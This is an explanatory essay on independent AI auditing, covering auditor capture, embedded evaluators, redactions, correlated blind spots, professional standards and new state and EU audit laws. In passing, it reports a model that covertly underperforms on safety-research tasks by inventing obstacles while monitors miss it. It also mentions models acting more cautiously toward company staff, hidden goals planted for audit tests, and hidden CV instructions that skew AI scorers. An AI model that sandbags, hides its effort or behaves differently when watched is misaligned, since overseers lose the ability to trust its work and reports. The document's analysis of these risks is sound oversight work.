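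That is evidence against the strongest form of the second premise, that paid auditors always tell their clients what they want to hear. The European Commission also receives these auditors' reports and can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, so an auditor who missed an obvious breach could be embarrassed if the Commission's own investigation found it.

But an auditor can fail a platform on a missing form and still accept a weak argument about its recommendation algorithm, so the negative opinions don't show that the auditors were strict on the most important issues. Brown's account of these audits suggests this is a real danger. Each firm also devised its own criteria for algorithms, so a platform had some influence over the criteria when it chose its auditor.

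The Act has no equivalent of Gujarat's random repeat measurements, so nobody can say how many faults the auditors missed or played down. The market also has only a few, very large clients, so an audit firm that loses one may find it hard to replace that client.

### Other ways to pay

Donors can pay for audits instead. METR runs mainly on donations, has taken no money from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. This removes the most direct conflict of interest. However, METR needs the significant amount of free model access that developers give it for its research, so a developer could still do it a good deal of harm by withdrawing that access.

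Companies can also finance auditors on a scale that donors would struggle to match. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Accenture's staff will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding such work.

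Accenture is huge and doesn't depend on Anthropic for its survival. But it earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so a damaging finding could hurt its own sales. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that independent evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether a billion-dollar partnership meets that standard depends on its terms, including how easily either side can leave.

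Anthropic has also proposed legislation that would partly resemble Gujarat's system. According to The Decoder, large developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a system of ratings and assignments would prevent "evaluator shopping". The proposal will need to specify who pays the evaluator, because a fee from the developer is itself a financial tie.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

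In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that every frontier developer have a team of outside evaluators working inside the company permanently, with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. He cites as a precedent bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees.

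The main argument for placing auditors inside a company is that a visitor sees only what the company thinks to show. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, points to Amodei's admission that, in Anthropic's long public reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An auditor who attends meetings and can talk to an engineer over lunch may learn about a problem that nobody thought to write down.

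The six METR employees now at Anthropic use its offices, equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation.

Critics think evaluators who work inside a company will come to see its problems as its staff do. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo expects evaluators who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks to make friends with the staff and find it harder to criticise them. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

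Yet Chiodo also says that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are no more useful to them than none. This makes the problem hard to avoid, since auditors learn the most from the same conversations that lead to friendships.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR was already too close to Anthropic before its staff moved in. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time.

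The last objection does weaken the comparison with banks. A bank can't remove its supervisors after a critical report, because they work for the state. Anthropic's promise is voluntary, so breaking it would be embarrassing but not illegal. Legislation could solve that problem, but it wouldn't prevent friendships between auditors and the staff they audit.

METR's reviews are some evidence against capture, because METR publicly criticised Anthropic's arguments in them. But it accepted the company's overall risk rating each time, which one would expect if the ratings were right, but also if METR had become a little too sympathetic. A better test would be to give the same evidence to a second team with no contact with the company and compare the conclusions. Rotating the embedded staff every year or two would also help, but it would mean losing people just as they had learned how the company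 works.

Working from inside a company could also affect how the models behave. The research organisation Transluce studied how models respond to different users and found that they tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously, with longer and more critical reasoning. The effects were small on average, but evaluators who use employee accounts may see slightly better behaviour than the public does. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the reasoning of newer models no longer shows that they have recognised the user, which makes the effect harder to spot.

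### Who decides what to remove

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that evaluators will have the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic can still remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but it has promised not to remove findings just because they are unfavourable.

Chiodo says that a company which reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That is too strong, because a report that explained how to steal a model's weights would make everyone less safe. Edwards makes a better objection when she predicts that decisions about removals will be political and commercial, not technical. The word "proprietary" could cover most of what happens inside an AI company, and Anthropic decides what it means.

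According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic stated in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that a speed-up of more than two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but omitting the possibility of a higher figure made the company sound more certain than it was.

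Removals do not always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. A statement like this is useful because a company can't easily make it on its own behalf.

A stronger safeguard is to give regulators the full audit report. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform may remove confidential information from the published version, but it must send the complete report to the European Commission and the national regulator, with its reasons for the removals. If frontier AI developers had the same duty, they could still protect real secrets, but they would have to justify each removal to regulators who could see what was removed.

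### Whether staff can speak to the auditor

Access to people does little to help an evaluator if those people are afraid to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the company and the researchers disagree about why.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

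Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate how its models broke into Hugging Face, and Korbak says talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors into the company.

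The published evidence doesn't show which account is right, and both could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while telling an investigator something useful. To judge the case, an outsider would need to see the policy, what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised them to tell METR.

Whoever is right, the dismissals could make other employees afraid to talk to evaluators in future audits, because they don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong. Suppose 20 employees know about a fault and each has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. If they decide independently, the evaluator has a 99% chance of hearing about it. If fear reduces each employee's chance to 2%, the evaluator's chance falls to 33%.

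A company can limit this damage by agreeing in writing, before the evaluators arrive, what staff may discuss with them. It could let staff tell evaluators anything relevant to safety, and instead require the evaluators to keep it confidential. Employees would then not have to guess whether a truthful answer could get them fired.

### When the auditor is an AI system

An auditor's independence usually depends on its personal and financial ties. An AI auditor's independence also depends on what it has in common with the system it audits. Suppose a vendor's CV-scoring tool and a testing firm's automated auditor use the same language model. A hidden instruction in a CV that skews the tool's score is then likely to skew the auditor's findings too, even if the two companies have no ties.

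Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, set out the arithmetic. If two systems miss a fault with probabilities *p* and *q*, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both miss it is:

pq + ρ × √[p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)]

Suppose each system misses 10% of faults. If the misses are independent, their correlation ρ is 0 and 1% of faults get past both systems. If ρ is 0.5, the share that gets past both is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. If ρ is 1, the systems miss the same faults, so the second catches none that the first missed.

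Adding more copies of the same auditor barely helps, because extra copies can't catch the faults that every copy misses. For example, a correlation of 0.5 between the systems' misses could arise if they all missed the same 5.3% or so of faults and each missed a random 5% of the rest.

| Number of systems | Faults that all miss, with independent misses | Faults that all miss, with the shared blind spot |
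|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.3% |
| 10 | Almost none | 5.3% |

The same problem affects panels of AI judges, which evaluators use to score large numbers of outputs. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. This suggests that using models from different companies reduces the correlation between judges less than one might hope.

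Human checks aren't fully independent either. In a classic experiment, 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Some inputs are hard for everyone. Still, a human who repeats an important check doesn't share a model's training data or filters, and so is less likely to miss the same problems.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales:

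- **Control:** who appoints and pays the auditor;
- **Shared components:** how much technology the auditor has in common with the audited system;
- **Evidence:** who could have altered the records without anyone noticing.

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. An audit by METR that relied on logs under Anthropic's control would get at most 1, even though Anthropic doesn't pay METR, and so would an audit of the same logs by another team of Anthropic employees. Most readers would care about the difference between these two audits, but the overall grade doesn't show it, so an auditor should publish all three grades.

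The paper also calculates that an internal audit of an AI agent, using a human team, a second agent and the provider's logs, would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure is modelled, not measured, and assumes, among other things, that 90% of a same-family auditor's failures are shared and that the internal team has a 60% chance of reporting what it finds.

Even records that nobody can alter may be incomplete. An automated auditor might read only the first half of a file and still produce a secure record of that half. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to show what it covers, what it leaves out and whether the check finished. Anthropic's first search for test runs that had reached real systems had a gap of this kind.

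### What automated auditors have found and missed

Automated auditors can cover far more material than people can. No human team could have read the hundreds of millions of transcripts in Anthropic's later scan, but the quality of the results is limited by how well the scanner recognises incidents.

Tests with planted faults give a better idea of what such tools miss. In July 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that they had hidden a goal in a model and that an AI agent found it in 13% of its investigations. When another agent combined the findings of many investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. Newer agents are probably better, but the result is a reason not to be reassured by one clean automated audit.

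An AI auditor may also do worse work than it can. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research, and about 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this.

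The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, which included tasks such as teaching models to evade monitors. Many audits would raise no such doubts, and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap, so the finding doesn't mean that AI auditors generally hold back. But red-team testing involves similar tasks, and if an auditor stopped trying without saying so, its report would list few faults, just as a report on a safe system would.

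Planted errors are used to test human recruiters, and they can also be used to test AI auditors. A testing firm could hide 50 known faults in an AI auditor's ordinary work, describe half of the tasks as safety audits and half as routine debugging, and compare how many faults the auditor finds under each description. The firm should also count false alarms, because an auditor that flags everything will find all 50 faults.

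## Professional standards: who is qualified to audit AI

A client can test an auditor directly by hiding known faults in a system and seeing whether the auditor finds them, but preparing such a test takes expertise that many clients lack. They will probably look for certificates and professional titles instead. The vendor of the scoring tool might advertise that it holds an ISO certificate, that licensed accountants have examined its controls, and that the auditor who signed the report has a credential in AI auditing. All three claims could be true even if nobody checked whether the CV converter leaves out employers.

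Each of these claims relies on a different kind of standard. A standard can apply to the AI system, the way the auditee manages AI, the audit, the audit firm, or the individual auditor.

| What the standard applies to | Example | What it requires | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system | AIUC-1, for AI agents | Safeguards and repeated technical testing | That the agent resists attacks nobody tried |
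| The auditee's management | ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, risk assessments, named responsibilities and internal audits | That any one product is accurate or fair |
| The audit | ISAE 3000, the American attestation standards and AEF-1 | Suitable conditions, evidence and reporting | That the criteria were the right ones |
| The audit firm | ISO/IEC 42006 | Competent staff, impartiality and enough time for each audit | That a particular audit was good |
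| The individual auditor | ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit | Earlier audit qualifications and an exam | That the person can find faults in a real system |

### Standards for the system and its management

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. The organisation has to adopt an AI policy, decide who is responsible for what, assess the risks and the effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct problems. The organisation also has to choose which of the standard's listed controls apply to it and explain any that it leaves out.

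If the vendor had a certificate, it would be some evidence that a named person approves changes to the scoring tool and that staff record complaints, but not that the tool gives the right scores. The certificate has a scope, so a buyer should check that it covers the department that makes the tool.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents, publishes AIUC-1, a standard that applies more directly to the product. It covers areas such as security, reliability and data handling, and combines a review of safeguards with technical tests. An insurer has good reason to want accurate tests because it pays when an insured agent causes a loss, but it also has a reason to make the standard easy enough to attract customers.

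AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) launched a joint offering in 2026. AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, sets the criteria for testing an AI agent, while the AICPA's standards govern how an accountant gathers evidence and reports on it. An accountant who follows the AICPA's standards perfectly can still miss a weakness that AIUC-1 doesn't cover.

### Standards for the audit and the audit firm

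ISAE 3000, the international standard that defines reasonable and limited assurance, applies to almost any subject except historical financial statements. Practitioners must follow a code of ethics, work in a firm with a quality control system, and know enough about the subject to take responsibility for the conclusion. They can use an outside expert but must evaluate the expert's work. The standard contains no test for bias or safety, so those criteria must come from elsewhere.

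The American attestation standards work in much the same way. An *examination* gives reasonable assurance and a *review* gives limited assurance. In a third engagement, *agreed-upon procedures*, the accountant carries out steps the client has accepted and reports the results without an opinion. The vendor could ask an accountant to confirm that 300 name-swap tests took place and that no score changed by more than a point. The report would come from a licensed, independent accountant, but it would contain no opinion on whether 300 tests were enough or whether the tool was fair.

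AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations of frontier AI. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Its conditions address several of the problems in METR's reviews, such as who can remove findings. But an evaluator with full access and complete freedom to publish could still choose a poor benchmark.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certification bodies, including what their auditors need to know and how much time an audit should take. A national accreditation body can check whether a certification body meets these requirements. A certificate from an accredited body is therefore better evidence than one from a firm that nobody has assessed.

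Even when a vendor has an accredited certificate, it may be the only one that has tested its tool. The accreditation body checks the certification body, which checks how the vendor manages its AI.

### Credentials for individuals

ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure information systems, offers a credential called Advanced in AI Audit. Candidates must already hold a recognised audit qualification, such as ISACA's own for information systems auditors, and pass an exam on AI governance, operations and auditing methods. The credential shows that someone knows how auditors work and has studied AI, but an exam can't show whether they would notice a fault in practice, such as screening software that drops employers from two-column CVs.

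The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors is a professional body that promotes standards for this newer field. It can help its members agree on good practice, but it has no legal power over the profession. Anyone can audit algorithms without joining, and an auditor it expelled could keep working.

In medicine and accountancy, the state can stop an unfit practitioner from doing certain work. Most credentials in AI auditing are voluntary, so lacking one is weak evidence of incompetence, and some of the best red-team engineers may never have taken an audit exam.

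### How an audit can meet a standard and fail its purpose

American crime laboratories use *probabilistic genotyping* software to interpret samples that contain DNA from several people. The software calculates how likely the sample would be if a suspect had contributed to it, then divides that by how likely it would be if an unknown person had contributed instead. A result of one million means the sample is a million times as likely if the suspect contributed as if an unknown person did. A jury can hardly check such a figure, so it matters a great deal whether someone has tested the software properly.

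Jin and colleagues found in an April 2026 study that audits of this software could comply with the relevant standard without setting any limits on its use. To see why limits matter, suppose a standard requires a laboratory to test 200 mixtures and report the error rate. The laboratory tests 180 easy mixtures, each with plenty of DNA from two people, and 20 hard ones, each with traces from four people. The software makes no errors on the easy mixtures and two on the hard ones. The laboratory correctly reports an error rate of 1%, but the rate for hard mixtures is 10%. If prosecutors mainly need the software for hard mixtures, the 1% figure will mislead the court.

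The laboratory would have followed every step of this standard. The fault is in the standard, which doesn't require separate results for different kinds of sample or a statement of where the software becomes unreliable. Better training for the auditors would help only if they did more than the standard requires.

An audit of the scoring tool could fail in the same way if it reported a low overall error rate but no separate rate for two-column CVs. Before relying on a certificate, a buyer should therefore ask what the auditor could have left out and still issued it.

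### California's registry of AI auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. AB 1405 specifies who may carry out certain audits, and SB 813 lets the state recognise auditors with particular expertise in AI risk.

The first law, printed in full in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems for an AI system that are necessary to comply with state law.

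A New York City bias audit of the scoring tool would not be covered, because it concerns a law from outside California. An audit of whether the vendor's controls satisfy California's discrimination law probably would be. The independent child-safety audits that SB 1119, another new California law, requires of companion chatbot operators would probably be covered too, according to WilmerHale.

The law is less clear about who has to register. It defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system "on behalf of a third party", which suggests an outside firm working for a client. But the ban applies to any unregistered "person". Read literally, it could cover a company's internal auditors or an academic who checks a company's compliance without being asked. Lawmakers probably didn't intend that, and the agency can adopt regulations to clarify this.

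To register, an auditor provides contact details, a list of the California laws it audits against, any certifications, a description of its services of up to 500 words, and its standard procedure. The procedure must refer to the standards the auditor uses and explain the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate. The auditor can redact trade secrets.

The law sets no exam or minimum experience for registration. A registered firm must staff each audit with people who have the necessary knowledge and skills, but the firm itself judges whether they do unless someone complains. The registry must state that registration is not an endorsement. A registration number shows a client that the auditor has filed its details and can be removed for misconduct.

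A registered auditor must give the auditee a signed report that states the scope, the results and their basis, possible remedies, and any material gaps in the evidence or access. The auditor must also keep the supporting records for at least ten years. If a vendor refused to provide old versions of its model, the report would have to disclose any material gap this left.

However, auditors only have to list unassessed matters that were within the agreed scope, so the vendor could still keep the CV converter out of the report by excluding it from the scope at the start. The law also doesn't require anyone to publish the report.

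### Independence rules and the accountants' exemption

Registered auditors may not audit their own work or accept a relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An ordinary fee from the auditee does not by itself count as such a relationship.

Lawmakers weakened two rules on moving between auditor and auditee:

| | Earlier draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Moving from auditee to auditor | No audit of an organisation that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months | A 12-month bar only for people who had material responsibility for, or took a material part in, the matter being audited |
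| Moving from auditor to auditee | No job with the auditee for 12 months after the audit | No seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the auditee while taking part in the audit |

An engineer who built the CV converter would still have to wait a year before auditing it, but the vendor's former receptionist would not, which seems sensible. The second change is harder to defend, because an auditor could sign a favourable report and ask the vendor for a job days later. If the auditor had hoped for that job all along, the ban on discussing it during the audit would do little to keep the report impartial.

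Accountants licensed in California or permitted to practise there still have to register, but if they follow their own professional standards, the law treats them as meeting its requirements for independence and, in most cases, for the contents of reports. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates.

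The exemption spares accountants from following two sets of similar rules. It may also exempt them from any stricter independence rules the agency adopts later, because those would be among the requirements that accountants automatically satisfy. This is uncertain because accountants must comply with "all applicable professional standards", which might include the agency's.

For other auditors, a violation can lead to removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General, after a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. The law sets no fine of its own. It protects audit firm employees who report misconduct. This protection is valuable because employees may be the only people who know that a test described in an audit report never took place.

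Registration could be expensive. California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) gives the agency's estimate that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the lower figure, each would pay $50,000 a year, more than the $40,000 that the testing firm charged the vendor in the earlier example. The final cost may differ, and because the law only caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme, the state could charge less and pay the rest. If it doesn't, small firms and non-profits might not register.

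### Voluntary recognition under SB 813

SB 813 concerns *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The law gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for choosing IVOs and procedures for suspending them (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

An applicant must describe its qualifications, methods and measures. The agency has to consider whether the applicant can assess systems already in operation, employs people with enough technical expertise, and manages conflicts of interest. Auditees can pay an IVO, but the payment can't depend on the result. An IVO must also report every year on its methods and relevant changes in its funding. If it redacts the report, it generally has to explain what kind of material it removed and why.

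The law doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO, but it gives companies a modest incentive. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". That wording refers to the standard, not the auditor, so an audit by a firm that isn't an IVO might also count.

Earlier versions of the bill would have done much more. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have chosen private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model hurt someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Lawmakers later replaced this plan with a state commission.

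Under the July version of the bill, described in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the commission would have written two kinds of standards. A minimum standard would have tested whether a system complied with state law, and an advanced one whether it went substantially further. Lawmakers dropped the commission and its standards before the bill passed. Instead, the agency will identify existing standards with help from working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

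California will therefore decide who is qualified to assess models before it defines what a safe model is. That may be the only practical order, since the state needs experts to help define safety. But a company could truthfully say that a state-designated IVO assessed its model, and customers might wrongly conclude that the model met a state safety standard.

### What Connecticut and Virginia passed

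Published summaries disagree about which states have laws of this kind. WilmerHale places California alongside Connecticut and Virginia in imposing a state-recognised framework for AI audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from a group that campaigns for AI legislation, names California, Illinois and Virginia and leaves out Connecticut. The statutes show that the three IVO laws do very different things:

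| | California | Connecticut | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law sets up | A registry of auditors and voluntary recognition of IVOs | A pilot with at most five IVOs | A study of whether to have IVOs |
| Main dates | IVO criteria by January 2028; registry by January 2029 | October 2027 to March 2031 | Report due by 1 November 2026 |
| Who needs state approval | Anyone carrying out a covered audit, from 2029 | Only IVOs in the pilot | Nobody |
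| Whether developers must hire an auditor | No | No | No |
| Use of an audit in court | Relevant but not conclusive | Only in some private lawsuits | No provision |

Virginia has no audit framework. Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) requires a legislative commission to evaluate whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible and what it would cost. The commission has to examine licensing only if it recommends creating a framework. Illinois, by contrast, will require frontier developers to undergo audits from January 2028.

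Connecticut's legislature passed the pilot twice. The first version is in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), which became law on 27 May, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*. That pilot would run from July 2027 to June 2030. A second bill, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), moves the start to October 2027 and the end to March 2031. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) explains that the second version replaces the first with substantially similar provisions.

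Under the second version, an organisation applying to become an IVO proposes the harms it will check for, the level of risk it considers acceptable, and how it will measure that risk. Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection then decides whether to approve it. The act therefore lets applicants write much of the first draft of the safety goals, although Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, describes the state as setting them.

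This could let developers choose the easiest test. Suppose one IVO allows up to one dangerous answer per 1,000 attempts and another allows up to one per 100. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in 300 attempts would fail with the first and pass with the second. The department can prevent this by rejecting the looser proposal, but it would need the expertise to recognise the problem.

A developer can use its verification as evidence only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage that falls within the IVO's approved scope. It can't use the verification against the Attorney General or a state agency. It also loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO about something important or failed to make a correction that the IVO required.

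Under these limits, the vendor of the scoring tool probably could not use a verification to defend itself against a discrimination claim. But Connecticut's separate hiring rules let courts consider anti-bias testing, so the vendor's test results might still help its defense.

The act also requires each IVO to have a procedure for reassessing a model, and if necessary suspending its verification, when the developer makes a material change to the training data, the setting or the intended use. The department can remove an IVO if a serious weakness in the IVO's methods results in a verified model causing the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to check for. Few other schemes judge auditors by what happens after an approval.

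The department must work with researchers at the University of Connecticut to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, when the pilot will have run for only 15 months. Serious harms may be too rare to show in that time whether verified models are safer, but the researchers could compare how strict the IVOs were by giving them all the same model to assess.

### Britain and the European Union

AI auditors in Britain do not currently need a licence. The government's roadmap for AI assurance, published in September 2025, focuses first on the people who do the audits. It sets out plans for a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, which together could lead to professional certification. The government also considered accrediting audit firms but thought it too early, partly because there are few settled standards to accredit them against.

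The EU's AI Act uses *notified bodies*, organisations that national authorities designate to check certain products before sale. They must be independent of the companies they assess and have the necessary technical knowledge. Bodies that already check medical devices and other regulated products in the EU can also assess the AI in those products, once the authorities are satisfied that the bodies are competent to do so.

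Most high-risk AI systems that are not part of such products don't need a notified body. The main exception is biometric systems, such as facial recognition, but even their makers can do the assessment themselves if they fully apply the relevant official standards. A vendor of hiring software assesses its own product, so when the high-risk duties begin in December 2027, the scoring tool could carry the EU's CE mark without any outsider having tested it. An employer that wants an independent opinion will have to commission one.

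### Accountants, a new profession, or neither

People who want more AI audits disagree about who should do them, and some of their opponents think it is too early to license auditors.

The main argument for using accountants is that they already have rules on independence, evidence and reporting, and a regulator can take away their licence. A new profession would need years to set up a similar system. Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to the big accounting firms, which risk their reputation whenever they approve a company's accounts. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron.

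That example also supports the other side, because Arthur Andersen had licensed accountants, detailed standards and a famous name, and still approved Enron's accounts. Accountants also have less expertise in AI than in finance, as their trouble with algorithms in the European platform audits suggests. A firm can hire machine-learning specialists, but the partner who signs the report has to know enough to recognise a poor test.

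Supporters of a new profession think technical skill should come first. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by Fathom, describes a system in which the government sets safety outcomes, licensed experts verify them, and companies take part voluntarily because they benefit. METR's criticism of Anthropic's benchmark for covert capabilities is good evidence that expertise matters, because an auditor who only checked that the company had followed its procedure would probably have missed the flaw.

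But technical experts can be careless with evidence or too close to a client, just as accountants can. Fathom takes no money from corporations, but it sponsored SB 813, so it is not a neutral judge of whether IVOs will work.

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed an earlier version of Virginia's bill, saying it would add "regulatory complexity without clear evidence" of better protection. The industry has an obvious interest in avoiding audits, but the argument for waiting is serious. If experts don't agree on how to establish that a model is safe, a licence can show only that the auditor is honest and well trained, yet the public may take it to mean that the model is safe. Companies may also keep using a weak test for years because the law has approved it.

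Anthropic once made a milder version of this argument. The Californian committee's analysis quotes the company as writing in 2024 that the appropriate standards weren't obvious and that the way to find them was to build a trial system. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He wanted the authorities to be able to block or reverse the release of models that failed.

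The argument for waiting to set rules is much stronger for some audits than for others. Auditors already know how to rerun a rejected application with the missing job restored, compare selection rates, or check whether a company kept a written promise, so there is little reason to wait for that work. However, there is no agreed test for whether a frontier model would sabotage its developer. An auditor can still examine the evidence and publish a reasoned opinion, as METR does, but a certificate that protects the developer in court would be premature.

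For most audits, the best arrangement is probably a mixed team that follows accountants' rules on evidence and independence and gives specialists real authority over the technical conclusions. If the specialists think a test is too weak, the partner who signs the report shouldn't be able to overrule them without recording the disagreement.

### The skills an audit team needs

AB 1405 requires the members of an audit team to have the necessary skills between them, which is more realistic than expecting one person to have them all. The skills depend on the role:

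| Role | What the team must be able to do | Who might provide the skills |
|---|---|---|
| Decision auditor | Apply the rule behind the decision, rebuild a case from logs and old model versions, draw a random sample, and test whether human review changes anything | An experienced recruiter or caseworker, a lawyer and a data engineer |
| Bias detection analyst | Handle small groups and missing data, design paired tests, look for causes, and protect sensitive information | A statistician and someone who knows how the employer collected the data |
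| Fairness auditor | Choose and defend a criterion, explain what it sacrifices, apply discrimination law, and judge what the job requires | A lawyer, an occupational psychologist, a statistician and people whom the system affects |
| Red-team engineer | Attack models and ordinary software, keep tests away from outsiders, judge severity, and report flaws safely | A security engineer, a machine-learning engineer and an expert in the harm being tested |

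Every team also needs someone who can interview staff, notice missing evidence and write a conclusion that doesn't go beyond what the tests showed. These are the skills accountants and internal auditors are most likely to bring. A safety audit of a frontier developer also needs people who understand how companies train and monitor large models, and few of them work outside those companies.

Credentials cover only some of the skills an audit needs. A team whose members all hold ISACA's credential might run an orderly audit of the scoring tool but misread a result based on 17 applicants. Statisticians might catch that error, calculate every ratio correctly and still never ask whether the recruiters open the files. A client should therefore ask who will do each part of the work and what similar work that person has done, and confirm that the experts named in the proposal will do the work themselves.

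A client with a large contract to award could test the bidders by hiring an independent expert to plant ten realistic faults in a copy of the scoring tool and giving each firm the same number of days to find them. A firm that normally finds 90% of such faults has about a 93% chance of finding at least eight, compared with about 5% for a firm that normally finds half. This would cost more than checking certificates, but it would measure the fault-finding skill the client is paying for.
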